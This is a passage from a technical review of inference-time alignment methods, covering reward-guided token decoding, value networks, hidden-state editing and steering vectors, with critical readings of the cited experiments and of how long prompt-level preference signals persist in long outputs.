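The target is still the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective. Its probability for a prefix is the sum over every response that begins that way. Dividing the sum for the prefix h_t plus a token a by the sum for h_t alone gives

π(a | h_t) ∝ π_ref(a | h_t) exp( V(h_t + a) / β )

where the value V of a prefix h satisfies

exp( V(h) / β ) = E[ exp( r(x, y) / β ) ], with the reference model writing the rest of y

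This is the value from the soft Bellman equation, where V here includes the reward for the last token. The average is over the reference model's continuations, but the exponential gives more weight to those with high rewards, which the optimal policy favours.

There are far too many continuations to compute this average exactly, so practical methods replace V with something cheaper.

### Scoring unfinished text

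The simplest substitute is the reward model's score for the text so far. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, score each of the k most probable next tokens by

log π_ref(a | h_t) + w r(h_t + a)

where w sets the strength of the guidance. The software then takes the token with the highest score or samples from a softmax over the scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still gives this as the general form of token-level guidance.

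A reward model's score for a fragment can differ from the fragment's value. In the two-token example, a reward model could score all four complete responses perfectly and still give −1 to A alone and 1 to B alone. With w = 1, the guided model would then start with A 12% of the time instead of 61%. If the reward model scored both fragments zero, guidance would have no effect until the last token. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a reward model trained on complete responses with the Bradley–Terry loss can give an unfinished response any score.

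A real network generalises from its training text, so its scores for fragments are not random, but they can still be poor. *TreeBoN* (2024) found that, for responses longer than 128 tokens, a reward model's score for the first third had little correlation with its score for the whole.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, but this figure comes from the same reward model that guided the text. GPT-4 rated the guided answer at least as good as the greedy one in 64.33% of comparisons, which is better evidence. The answers had at most 128 tokens. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) later found that longer ARGS answers often turned into gibberish.

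To address this, Rashid and colleagues also train the reward model on prefixes, giving each prefix the label of its complete response, as POET does. On summaries of Reddit posts written by GPT-2 Large, the average reward rose from 1.57 with ARGS to 2.36, close to PPO's 2.41. On the dialogues, with Llama 2 7B, it rose only from −0.97 to −0.88, and each figure had a standard error of about 0.19. Sampling ten complete responses and keeping the best reached 0.17, but this takes 900% more computation than generating one ordinary response. Guidance with ten candidates per token and a reward model one-twentieth the size of the language model takes 47% more.

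### Learning the value of a prefix

Another option is to train a separate network to predict the reward from a prefix. In Controlled Decoding, which Mudgal, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), the network predicts the average reward if the reference model writes the rest. One version samples responses from the reference model and fits the prediction at every prefix to the final reward:

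L = ½ Σ_t ( V_θ(h_t) − r(x, y) )²

A single final reward is a noisy target, but the squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average reward. The other version, CD-Q, trains each prediction to match the average prediction one token later and uses the actual reward only at the end. It can learn from stored responses that other models wrote.

Replacing V with this average gives the same short-sighted solution as TBPO's theorem. In the two-token example, that solution starts with A only half the time. *Q♯* (2025) makes this objection to Controlled Decoding and learns the soft value instead, reporting higher accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. When β is large, the soft value exceeds the average by about the variance of the reward divided by 2β. After A, the average is 1, and the soft value is 1.05 at β = 10 but 1.43 at β = 1. Using the average therefore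 makes little difference when guidance is gentle (large β), but when guidance is strong (small β), it undervalues prefixes from which a good ending is possible but unlikely.

In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, guiding every token did little for helpfulness and harmlessness. Guiding blocks of tokens worked better. This method samples K continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats. When the reward was the length of the answer, CD-Q with six continuations per block did about as well as choosing the best of 50 complete responses. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it did worse than choosing the best of K complete responses, and shorter blocks generally did worse than longer ones. The value networks were also less accurate than the reward model used to train them. Given two complete responses, they scored the preferred one higher 63%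 of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

More recent work has not made these values reliable. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) trained a value network on 10,000 prompts with ten Llama 3 8B Instruct responses each, scored by a Skywork reward model. The network's estimates of the reward of likely completions were not meaningful, although the same architecture had worked with responses from Qwen3 8B. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) avoids the problem by resampling the endings of complete responses and scoring only complete text, but the model has to write much of the response more than once.

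### Reward models that factor over tokens

GenARM changes the form of the reward model so that it produces a score for every token. The reward of a response is its log-probability under a second language model π_r:

r(x, y) = Σ log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

Xu and colleagues train π_r on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. At each step, the guided model samples from

π(a | h_t) ∝ π_ref(a | h_t) π_r(a | h_t)^(1/β)

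The GenARM paper proves that a reward model written as a log-probability is as expressive as any other. Subtracting the logarithm of Σ exp(r), summed over all possible responses to the prompt, turns any reward r into a log-probability. As with reward shaping, this leaves the preferences and the optimal policy unchanged. The paper concludes that GenARM can steer a frozen model to any distribution that a conventional reward model can.

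The conclusion holds for the scores of complete responses, but the sampling rule rescales the probabilities after every token, which generally gives a different distribution. Suppose the reference model in the two-token example still starts with A half the time, but then writes D 90% of the time. The preference labels don't change, so π_r still gives A a probability of 0.607, and at β = 1 the guided model starts with A 60.7% of the time. The optimal policy does so only 37.6% of the time, because making C likely after A now incurs a large KL penalty. GenARM's token scores do not account for how the reference model tends to continue. The advantage is that the same reward model can guide different language models.

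On 300 of Anthropic's dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answer to that of ARGS in 65% of comparisons and preferred ARGS's in 26%. Against a DPO-trained model, GenARM won 48% and lost 45%, while ARGS won 24% and lost 71%. Generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds with GenARM and 7.7 with ARGS. It took 131 seconds with Transfer-Q, which extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 more tokens before scoring them. A GenARM reward model with 7 billion parameters also guided a Tulu 2 model with 70 billion, closing more than 70% of the gap on AlpacaEval 2 between the Tulu model and its DPO-trained version.

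### Using a DPO model as the guide

A DPO-trained model and its reference model already provide a score for every token, their log-ratio. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, choose the token that maximises

log [ π_DPO(a | h_t) / π_ref(a | h_t) ]

among tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least a tenth of the most probable token's. Without this filter, the rule produces degenerate text. A word that grammar requires may have a probability near 1 under both models, which makes its log-ratio almost zero, while a very rare word can get a high score from a tiny increase in probability.

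At DPO's optimum, the log-ratio includes future value, so using it as a guide avoids the arbitrary scores of ARGS. However, that value is based on the DPO model writing the rest of the response, and Alignment-Aware Decoding departs further from the reference model than DPO does. In the example where the reference model usually writes D after A, DPO lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.376. Alignment-Aware Decoding therefore starts with B and gets a reward of 1, although it would have chosen C after A and got a reward of 2.

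The researchers trained each DPO model on a tenth of the available pairs and scored the results with a reward model trained on all of them. The table shows average rewards for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Emulated fine-tuning, the strongest baseline, adds a multiple of the log-ratio to the reference model's log-probabilities.

| Decoding method | Argilla data | UltraChat data |
|---|---|---|
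| Greedy, reference model | 1.59 | 0.58 |
| Greedy, DPO model | 2.48 | 0.68 |
| Best of two samples, DPO model | 3.02 | 0.85 |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 4.54 | 1.04 |
| Alignment-Aware Decoding | 5.64 | 2.21 |

On the UltraChat data, DPO had hardly improved the model, so part of the gain may come from amplifying a change that longer or stronger training would have made. Emulated fine-tuning, which also amplifies the change, achieved about two-thirds of the gain over greedy DPO on the Argilla data but only a quarter on UltraChat.

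Results on AlpacaEval were more mixed. Alignment-Aware Decoding beat greedy DPO in 73 to 77% of comparisons for four models trained on Skywork data. With Nectar data, it won 76% for both Llama models but only 44% and 54% for the two Qwen models. The method runs two models for every token, so it takes about as much computation as best-of-two and twice as much as greedy decoding. On Skywork data, best-of-four matched it using roughly twice its computation, but on Argilla data even best-of-50 did not match it.

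### Editing hidden states

RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a small value network on the language model's hidden states and edits those states during generation. At each token, it starts with no edit and repeatedly moves the edit u in the direction that raises the predicted value:

u ← u + α ∇V(s + u)

where s is the model's current state and α is the step size. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the edit changes with the text.

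Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, add preference pairs to the training of the value network. RE-Control's loss fits the value at each token to the value at the next, and at the last token to a reward model's score. Pref-CTRL adds two terms:

−log σ( V(s_c) − V(s_r) ) + ( V(s_own) − V(s_c) )²

Here s_c, s_r and s_own are the final states of the chosen response, the rejected response and a response the model wrote itself. The first term separates the chosen response from the rejected one, and the second discourages extreme values for the model's own text. Both terms apply only to finished responses, so a preference affects the values of earlier states only indirectly.

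With Vicuna 7B on the SHP dataset, Pref-CTRL's answers beat the human-written ones in 73.5% of cases when a Llama model was the judge, up from 66.8% for RE-Control. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the rate rose only from 53.5% to 53.7%. Across two models and two datasets, Pref-CTRL's gains over RE-Control under GPT-5.1 were 0.2 to 1.3 points, and DPO was 2 to 7 points ahead of Pref-CTRL. With the other model, Hermes 3 8B, on Anthropic's dialogues, Pref-CTRL scored 73.6% under the same judge, compared with 72.1% for best-of-N. Each edit takes 100 gradient steps, but these run through the small value network, and the language model writes only one response.

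### Whether accurate reward models guide well

All these methods depend on a reward model, which developers usually choose by how accurately it ranks complete responses. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this accuracy predicts how well a reward model guides generation. They used ARGS to guide generation with reward models that adapt to individual users, since fine-tuning a separate language model for each user would be too expensive.

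They also defined a second measure, policy accuracy, as the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher total score under the guided decoding rule:

s(y) = Σ_t [ log π_ref(y_t | h_t) + λ r(h_t, y_t) ]

where λ is the strength of the guidance. There were three datasets:

- **TLDR** contains summaries with two contrasting styles. The tests covered 31 new users with 100 preferences each.
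- **PRISM** contains real conversations and more varied preferences, with 139 new users and about 15 preferences each.
- **Pref-LaMP**, which the researchers built for the study, pairs the title that a researcher gave a paper with the title of a similar paper. It has 126 new users with about 49 preferences each, and the researcher's own title is a reference for judging generated ones.

The two accuracies agreed only weakly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree fully and averages 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on TLDR and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. On TLDR, the MPU-Avg method ranked 78% of pairs correctly, but its policy accuracy was only 53%, below the 62 to 65% of the unguided language models. LoRe was the exception, with about 81% or more on both measures.

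This is roughly what Rashid and colleagues' theorem would predict, since s(y) adds up the scores of every fragment and training constrained only the last one. The correlations are imprecise, because with about eight methods τ would often be 0.3 away from zero by chance. The PRISM tests of policy accuracy used one comparison per user, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 4 points. Guided scores are also sums over tokens, but the unguided model's score is an average, so differences in length may affect the comparison.

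Pref-LaMP directly tests whether a model follows users' preferences by comparing the titles it generates with the ones the users wrote. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the user's, and the self-scored win rate is how often a reward model scored the title it had guided above the unguided one.

| Guidance | Ranking accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) | Self-scored win rate (%) | ROUGE-1 |
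|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 45.5 |
| Global reward model, same for all users | 85.0 | 69.1 | 99.9 | 46.0 |
| Global reward model, averaged over tokens | 84.7 | 78.4 | 84.4 | 38.9 |
| GenARM | 83.9 | 72.1 | 99.8 | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 45.8 |
| Eight of the user's examples in the prompt | – | 74.7 | – | 47.4 |
| Eight examples, chosen for relevance | – | – | – | 48.9 |

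PReF ranked pairs little better than chance, yet its titles were about as close to the users' own as those from a reward model with 85% accuracy. The guided method with the highest policy accuracy produced some of the worst titles. Across methods and model sizes, neither ranking accuracy nor policy accuracy correlated positively with ROUGE-1. Self-scored win rates were the most misleading. GenARM's was near 100%, although its titles were slightly further from the users' own than unguided ones. Khanov and colleagues' 19.56% gain in reward relied on the same kind of circular test.

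The benchmark has weaknesses too. The two titles in a pair belong to different papers, so a reward model can often tell them apart by topic without learning anything about the user's style. This may be why a reward model that ignores the user did so well at ranking. Titles are also too short to show whether adherence fades over a long response. LoRe, MPU-Avg and the global reward model had ROUGE-1 scores within 0.05 points of one another at all four model sizes, which suggests that the choice of reward model hardly affected the text, perhaps because the guidance was weak.

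Putting the user's own examples in the prompt worked better than any reward model for Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, but not for the smallest model. This method doesn't require scoring partial responses. Rezk and colleagues recommend it to practitioners, which seems reasonable for short texts like these.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found that choosing among complete responses has more potential than guiding tokens. They sampled many responses from Qwen2.5 7B for nine personalised tasks. When they picked the response that best matched the user's own text, the match kept improving as they added samples, but picking with general reward models captured little of this gain. Some of the improvement is luck, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that shares the user's words by chance. But a small ranking network, trained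 on how closely sampled responses matched users' own texts, beat four general reward models on every dataset.

Ma and colleagues also used the network to guide decoding, adding its gradient to the logits whenever the language model was uncertain about the next token. This method required generating just one response, but it achieved only part of the gain from ranking complete responses. The network was trained on the hidden states at the ends of complete responses, so during decoding it was again scoring unfinished text.

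## Preference signals at the end of the prompt and how long they last

Pref-CTRL and most other guided decoding methods intervene throughout the response. A steering vector can do that too, but it can also be applied only once, at the end of the prompt. Whether a single intervention is enough depends partly on when the behaviour is determined. For example, a refusal may depend on the first word, while a rhyming poem needs a rhyme at the end of every line.

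### Reading and applying a steering vector

For every token it processes, a network computes a hidden state at each layer. To build a steering vector, researchers pick a layer and compare hidden states from examples with and without the behaviour they want. The simplest recipe subtracts one average from another:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Researchers can take the hidden states from the prompt or from the response. For the prompt, they give the model pairs of prompts, one asking for a formal answer and one for an informal answer, and read the state at the last prompt token, when the model has processed the request but has not begun to answer. For the response, they have the model write both kinds of answer and average the states over all the response tokens.

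To steer the model, software adds the vector to the hidden states at a chosen layer:

h_t ← h_t + αv

where α sets the strength. The software can do this for the prompt tokens, for each generated token, or for both. The state at the last prompt token produces the prediction for the first response token. Steering only the generated tokens therefore comes too late to influence the first word, while steering the end of the prompt influences it directly.

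Researchers can apply a vector at different token positions from the one where they read it. Several studies take a vector from the end of the prompt and add it to every generated token.

### How the change reaches later tokens

A change at the last prompt token can reach the rest of the response through attention. In each attention layer, a token has a key, which affects how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The output for the token that the model is currently processing is

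o = Σ_j w_j u_j, with w_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d)

where q is the current token's query, k_j and u_j are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of the query. The model stores the keys and values of the prompt and reuses them for every new token. In the layers above the intervention, the steered token's keys and values therefore stay changed for the whole response.

If steering adds δ to the token's value without changing its key, the attention output changes by w_j δ. With equal attention to all tokens, this change would be 1% of δ with 100 tokens in the context and 0.1% with 1,000, so the effect would fade as the context grows. But real attention is uneven, and steering can also change the key so that the token attracts more attention. Tokens that have absorbed the change also pass it on.

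The effect of the signal can also last through the generated text. In one example from *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), the prompt asks for instructions to make a synthetic opioid. When only the last prompt token was steered, the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse. It might well have done so even if the altered activations had disappeared after the first word, because models tend to continue a refusal once they have begun it.

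Zhu and Zhu also prove that, in a single attention head, changing one existing token can exactly match the effect of adding a token to the prompt. This requires a direction that changes the token's key but not its value, so that steering can adjust attention separately from content. The proof holds the other hidden states fixed and constructs the change for a particular query. In OLMo 3 7B, the match was worse for queries further from those the change suited, and it generally worsened as the number of prompt or steered tokens grew. The theorem therefore describes one step of attention and does not show that steering and prompting produce the same response.

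A related result gives the strength that one steered token needs to stand in for many. If steering covers a set S of tokens with strength λ, the matching strength at a single token j is

λ_j = λ Σ_{i in S} w_i / w_j

If the tokens receive equal attention, steering 128 of them at strength 0.1 corresponds to steering one at strength 12.8. The match is exact only if steering doesn't change the attention weights. In a test with 100 prompts, steering one token at the predicted strength came closer to the attention output of full steering than using the other strengths tried.

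### Evidence that the prompt settles the behaviour

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to complete. A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of activations, could estimate how much the model favoured a task using activations at the token that ends the user's turn. On new tasks, its estimates correlated at 0.87 with the preferences that the model's choices revealed.

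To test whether the model uses the information at that token, the researchers ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the token's activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. Patching all layers at once changed the model's stated choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. When they patched just one of the network's roughly 60 layers at a time, the effect was near zero up to layer 24, above half from layer 28 to layer 34, and near zero again at layer 35.

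The model therefore seems to mostly choose before it writes, and later layers read that choice from the end of the user's turn. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Part of the signal was also about the task's position rather than its content. In a follow-up, patching between matching prompts changed 84% of choices, and patching into a prompt with two unrelated tasks still changed 31%.

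The probe could still read the preference in layers where patching no longer had any effect, so the model does not necessarily use a signal that a probe can read. Steering results from a larger model also support this. In Gemma, adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 1% to 99%. The probe was even more accurate in Qwen 3.5 122B, but steering moved the choice by only about 6 percentage points in a pilot with ten pairs. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged, so Gemma did not depend on it.

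The patching test covers a single choice between two tasks, so it doesn't show whether a preference still shapes the text several hundred tokens later. Response length provides more relevant evidence. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models wrote much shorter and less complete answers when the prompt banned commas or the word "the". Linear probes at the last prompt token predicted answer length with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.51 and 0.94 in five models. For the two base models with reported figures, R² was negative, meaning the probes did worse than guessing the average length every time.

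A probe could achieve these figures just by detecting the ban, so they are weaker evidence of a plan than they seem. The data included each of 40 questions with no ban, with commas banned, and with "the" banned. In a related test, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers shrank to 9% of their usual length without commas and 16% without "the". If lengths around those averages had a standard deviation of 20% of the usual length without a ban and 5% with one, knowing only which version of the prompt the model had received would give an R² of 0.92. Detecting the ban would also explain why R² was highest in the models whose answers shrank the most. Predicting differences in length among prompts with the same ban would be a better test.

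Other evidence that the models plan badly under a ban is more convincing. When Llama 3.1 8B answered freely and then rewrote the answer without the banned item, the rewrite was 96% as long as the unrestricted answer. When it wrote under the ban from the start, its answer was only 49% as long. The figures were 91% and 52% for Mistral 7B, and 59% and 13% for Qwen. The models could therefore write longer answers under the ban, at least with a draft to follow.

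#### Steering the prompt without steering the response

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, directly compared steering during the prompt with steering during the response. The model, Qwen 3.5 35B, acted as an agent in 50 simulated scenarios, where it could search the web, run code, work with files or ask the user for help. Yap built a vector for autonomy from activations at the last prompt token and added it at the same strength in different places.

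| Tokens steered | Questions to the user per scenario | Other tool calls per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Generated tokens only | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Prompt only | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Prompt and generated tokens | 0.12 | 2.10 |

Steering only the prompt had a statistically significant effect, but steering only the generated tokens did not. Yap concludes that the model commits to a behaviour while it processes the prompt. The table supports a weaker claim, because a study with 50 scenarios could easily miss a modest effect, and questions to the user did fall by 29% when only generated tokens were steered. Steering both also produced nearly twice as many other tool calls as steering the prompt alone, which would be surprising if the behaviour were already settled by the end of the prompt.

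The model's architecture may matter too. Three out of every four layers are recurrent, meaning they compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state instead of keeping a separate key and value for each token. Yap suggests that this state carries the decision forward, which is possible, but the study has no ordinary transformer for comparison. Each scenario could also run for up to five turns, and processing the conversation before each turn may have renewed the prompt steering, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect of steering once lasts.

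#### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu tested brief steering in ordinary transformers. Their method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last prompt token and stops after one or five tokens. In four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, they compared it with steering every token. The tasks covered safety, sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a math problem.

The comparison measured control (how often the model showed the intended behaviour) and retained ability (accuracy on MMLU-Pro or MATH-500). Steering every token sometimes gave more control than steering a short prefix, but it usually lowered accuracy more. Steering a short prefix often kept much of the control. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but lowered accuracy somewhat. These accuracy losses are plausible because continued steering also disturbs tokens unrelated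 to the intended behaviour, such as those in a calculation.

Increasing the strength partly made up for a shorter prefix. Prompting was a good alternative for sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, but steering was better for safety and for leaving the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box their answers, so a prompt asking for plain text has to overcome that tendency.

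The formatting tasks are the best evidence of a lasting effect, because the steering ended long before the model wrote its final answer. The effect may have lasted because the altered activations continued to influence the model, or because the opening led to reasoning that usually ends in the desired format. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. One could do so by recomputing the activations from the generated text without the steering, then letting the model continue.

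### What steering during the response can still change

Other experiments found large effects from steering only generated tokens. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The target behaviours included mentioning a particular thing, adopting a style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. Steering counted as successful if a judge model detected the target behaviour and the text was still readable.

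The study mainly asked where to read the vector. The table shows average success rates across the three models, in percent.

| Text from which the vector comes | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6 | 33.3 |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Answer only | 21.6 | 19.8 |

On average, vectors from the last prompt token worked best, although Qwen did slightly better with vectors averaged over the prompt and answer. Vectors taken only from answers that display the desired behaviour worked poorly. Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a model that is about to do something from one that has just done it. In 16 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, vectors read just before the answer also worked far better than vectors from text that already contained the answer.

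The useful state can also occur in the middle of a response. In some of the most effective examples, the text gave earlier examples about dogs and then an unfinished answer, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The useful state came just before the model would write "dog". The end of the prompt may be a good place to read a vector simply because the whole response is about to begin.

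Such a state also contains information about the question and the unfinished sentence. To remove this information, Ye and colleagues subtract the state for the same ending without the instruction or earlier examples. For vectors built from averages, this worked better than subtracting ordinary negative examples, raising success from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama and from 58% to 73% in Qwen. These scores are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so a developer who had to fix these settings in advance should expect lower scores. Last-token vectors still outperformed answer averages when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions.

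These results show that steering the response does not always come too late. They do not contradict Yap's finding about one model, because the architecture, the behaviours and the vectors all differ. Whether an agent asks for help may depend on an early decision, while a model has a new opportunity to express a style in every sentence.

#### Steering near the relevant word

Some behaviours depend on a particular later word. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense of verbs. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to repeat "It is snowing", and they tried to steer it to the past tense. Steering the last prompt token changed nothing. Steering the generated token just before the verb produced "It was snowing", but steering that began at the verb was too late to change it.

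Steering all the verb tokens in the prompt also worked for this sentence, but prompt steering failed when the model had to convert a sentence to another tense. This part of the study used only three examples per task, so it illustrates that timing matters but doesn't show how general the pattern is. Steering for too long could change the topic or make the text degenerate.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, automate the choice of when to steer. Their controller, CLABS, measures how far each token's hidden state points in the desired direction. With s_t as that measurement on a standardised scale and s* as the target, the shortfall is e_t = s* − s_t. The controller also keeps a running average of past shortfalls and uses both to set the probability of steering a token:

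m_t = (1 − b) m_{t−1} + b e_t

p_t = p_0 + c_1 e_t + c_2 m_t, limited to between 0 and 1

where b determines how quickly the average forgets. Suppose p_0 is 0.2, b and c_1 are 0.1, and c_2 is 0.2. If one token falls short by 1 after a stretch that was on target, the probability of steering it is 0.32. If the text has fallen short by 1 for a long time, the probability approaches 0.5. Steering therefore increases when the response drifts and decreases once it recovers.

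The experiments compared methods at equal budgets, meaning the share of generated tokens each could steer. The methods steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reduce toxicity or to induce fear or sadness. At the smallest budgets, CLABS and a simpler method without memory changed the behaviour two to three times as much as steering at random or where the model was uncertain. On the emotion tasks, CLABS steered about half of the tokens and achieved 89 to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

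The next table shows how steering Gemma against toxicity changed its answers to ordinary instructions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 mini preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

| Tokens steered | Win rate (%) | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
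|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0 | 0.91 |
| Half, chosen at random | 50.1 | 30.2 | 0.81 |
| Half, where the model is uncertain | 54.0 | 28.1 | 0.84 |
| Half, where alignment is lowest | 57.1 | 24.5 | 0.89 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 56.2 | 23.9 | 0.90 |
| All | 43.2 | 41.2 | 0.68 |

The choice of tokens clearly matters, since steering randomly chosen tokens at the same budget did more damage and had less effect. Memory mattered less for quality, as the simpler method had a slightly higher win rate and CLABS had slightly better fluency. Distinct-2 measures variety within a response, so responses could still have become more similar to each other.

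Eshraghi and colleagues provide good evidence that a response can drift in ways that later steering can correct. They did not test a push at the end of the prompt, so their results do not show that one would have failed. Zhu and Zhu compared short prefixes with steering that decayed or adapted its strength over the response. The longer interventions gave more control in several cases but did not consistently improve both control and ability.

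#### Transfer and combination

Continued steering can also fail because the vector is poor. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences from averages over response tokens. With Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors worked well for a formal tone, bullet points and step-by-step structure. They did badly for rhyme and screenplays, where the model has to do different things at different points but the vector pushes every token in the same direction.

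Many vectors that worked on short general questions also had less effect when the model had to write an email or summarise a document. A few had more effect, including the one for tweet-style writing. The researchers used different judges and scales for the two settings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the variation between traits suggests that the vectors captured something about the original task as well as the style.

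Combining two vectors lowered the average expression of the traits by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and method. The methods that preserved expression best often produced incoherent text, while one method in Qwen scored 97 for coherence but lost 40 points of expression. With four vectors, most methods expressed the traits weakly or not at all. Some of this loss comes from averaging, which gives each of four equal-length vectors a quarter of its original weight unless someone increases the overall strength.

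The results of Ye and colleagues suggest another reason for caution. Subbiah and colleagues averaged over response tokens, which is close to the weakest way of extracting a vector in Ye and colleagues' comparison, although they also subtracted negative examples. Vectors from the end of the prompt might transfer or combine better, but neither study tested this.

### Fading and never following

A preference can fail late in a response because its influence has faded or because the model never followed it. To tell these apart, one has to measure adherence at different points in the same responses. Let A(t) be the share of responses that satisfy the preference in part t when the prompt requests it, and let A_0(t) be the share that do so without the request. The effect of the request is

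F(t) = A(t) − A_0(t)

If F starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.3, the preference has faded, whereas if F is 0.3 throughout, most responses never followed it. Subtracting A_0 is necessary because long texts also change for other reasons. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), for example, reports that a judge's ratings fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 when models were forced to write 16,000 tokens at temperature 1. In such text, the effect of a request for vivid writing would seem to fade even if the request still influenced the model as strongly as it did at the start.

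A model can fail to follow a large number of instructions even if their influence doesn't fade. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports on five models writing a short essay while following up to 160 simple rules. With 80 or more rules, almost no essay satisfied all of them. But this measure is very strict, since a model that followed each rule independently with probability 0.95 would satisfy all 80 only 1.7% of the time, however well it remembered them.

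Other failures are easier to mistake for fading when outputs are longer. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) describes tests requiring 5 to 500 sections, some of which had to meet constraints. Most models did well on the shorter tasks. When the task required 100 constrained sections out of 500, no model delivered more than 40, and two models produced fewer correct sections than they had in the 200-section task. LongWriter failed at every length, so it seems never to have followed the constraints. The other models' decline could be due to fading, but stopping early would also reduce the number of correct sections. Scores by position within the 500-section outputs would be more informative than totals from tasks of different lengths.

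#### Preferences over a conversation

PrefEval, a benchmark from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), tests a longer gap. A user states a preference and, after up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, asks a question for which the preference matters. A judge model records whether the answer violates the preference, whether it acknowledges it, and whether it gets it wrong, which helps distinguish ignoring a preference from misremembering it.

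PrefEval also has a multiple-choice task, which tests whether the model can recognize an answer that follows the preference without having to write one. Comparing short and long conversations can show whether the model follows the preference less as turns accumulate. But PrefEval gives each answer a single verdict, so it can't show whether an answer began by following the preference and then drifted. Its closest evidence of such drift is an answer that correctly acknowledges the preference but still violates it.

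One proposed cause of fading is a drop in attention to the prompt as the text grows. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) treats this drop as a warning sign and measures it in the last layer. Some drop is unavoidable because attention weights sum to 1. If attention were spread equally over all tokens, a 100-token prompt would receive half of it after 100 response tokens and about 5% after 2,000. A model can still follow an instruction that receives little attention, especially if the text it has already written follows that instruction.

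Experiments that change the model's attention give better evidence. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested small Qwen 2.5 models that were told to answer only in French and then wrote 2,048 tokens. Extra attention to the instruction raised the share of responses entirely in French from 31% to 94% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and from 84% to between 94% and 100% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A response counted as a failure if it left French at any point, so these figures alone don't show that the failures happened because the instruction's influence faded.

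Eight-turn conversations with the larger model make it easier to separate initial failures from later ones. The user wrote in English and kept asking for the next chapter of a story. About 90% of the first replies were in French, compared with 81 to 87% in later turns, so the failure rate started at roughly 10% and then rose by 3 to 9 points. Without extra attention, 25 of the 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. With it, 27 to 29 did, depending on the setting, which is a small difference for a sample of this size.

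A constant boost in attention worked about as well as one that grew with the length of the text. If growing distance were the main problem, the growing boost should have worked better. The extra attention also had a drawback. When the larger model had to keep writing to a fixed length, the share of responses whose second half discussed the instruction itself rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

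#### A lasting effect from the prompt alone

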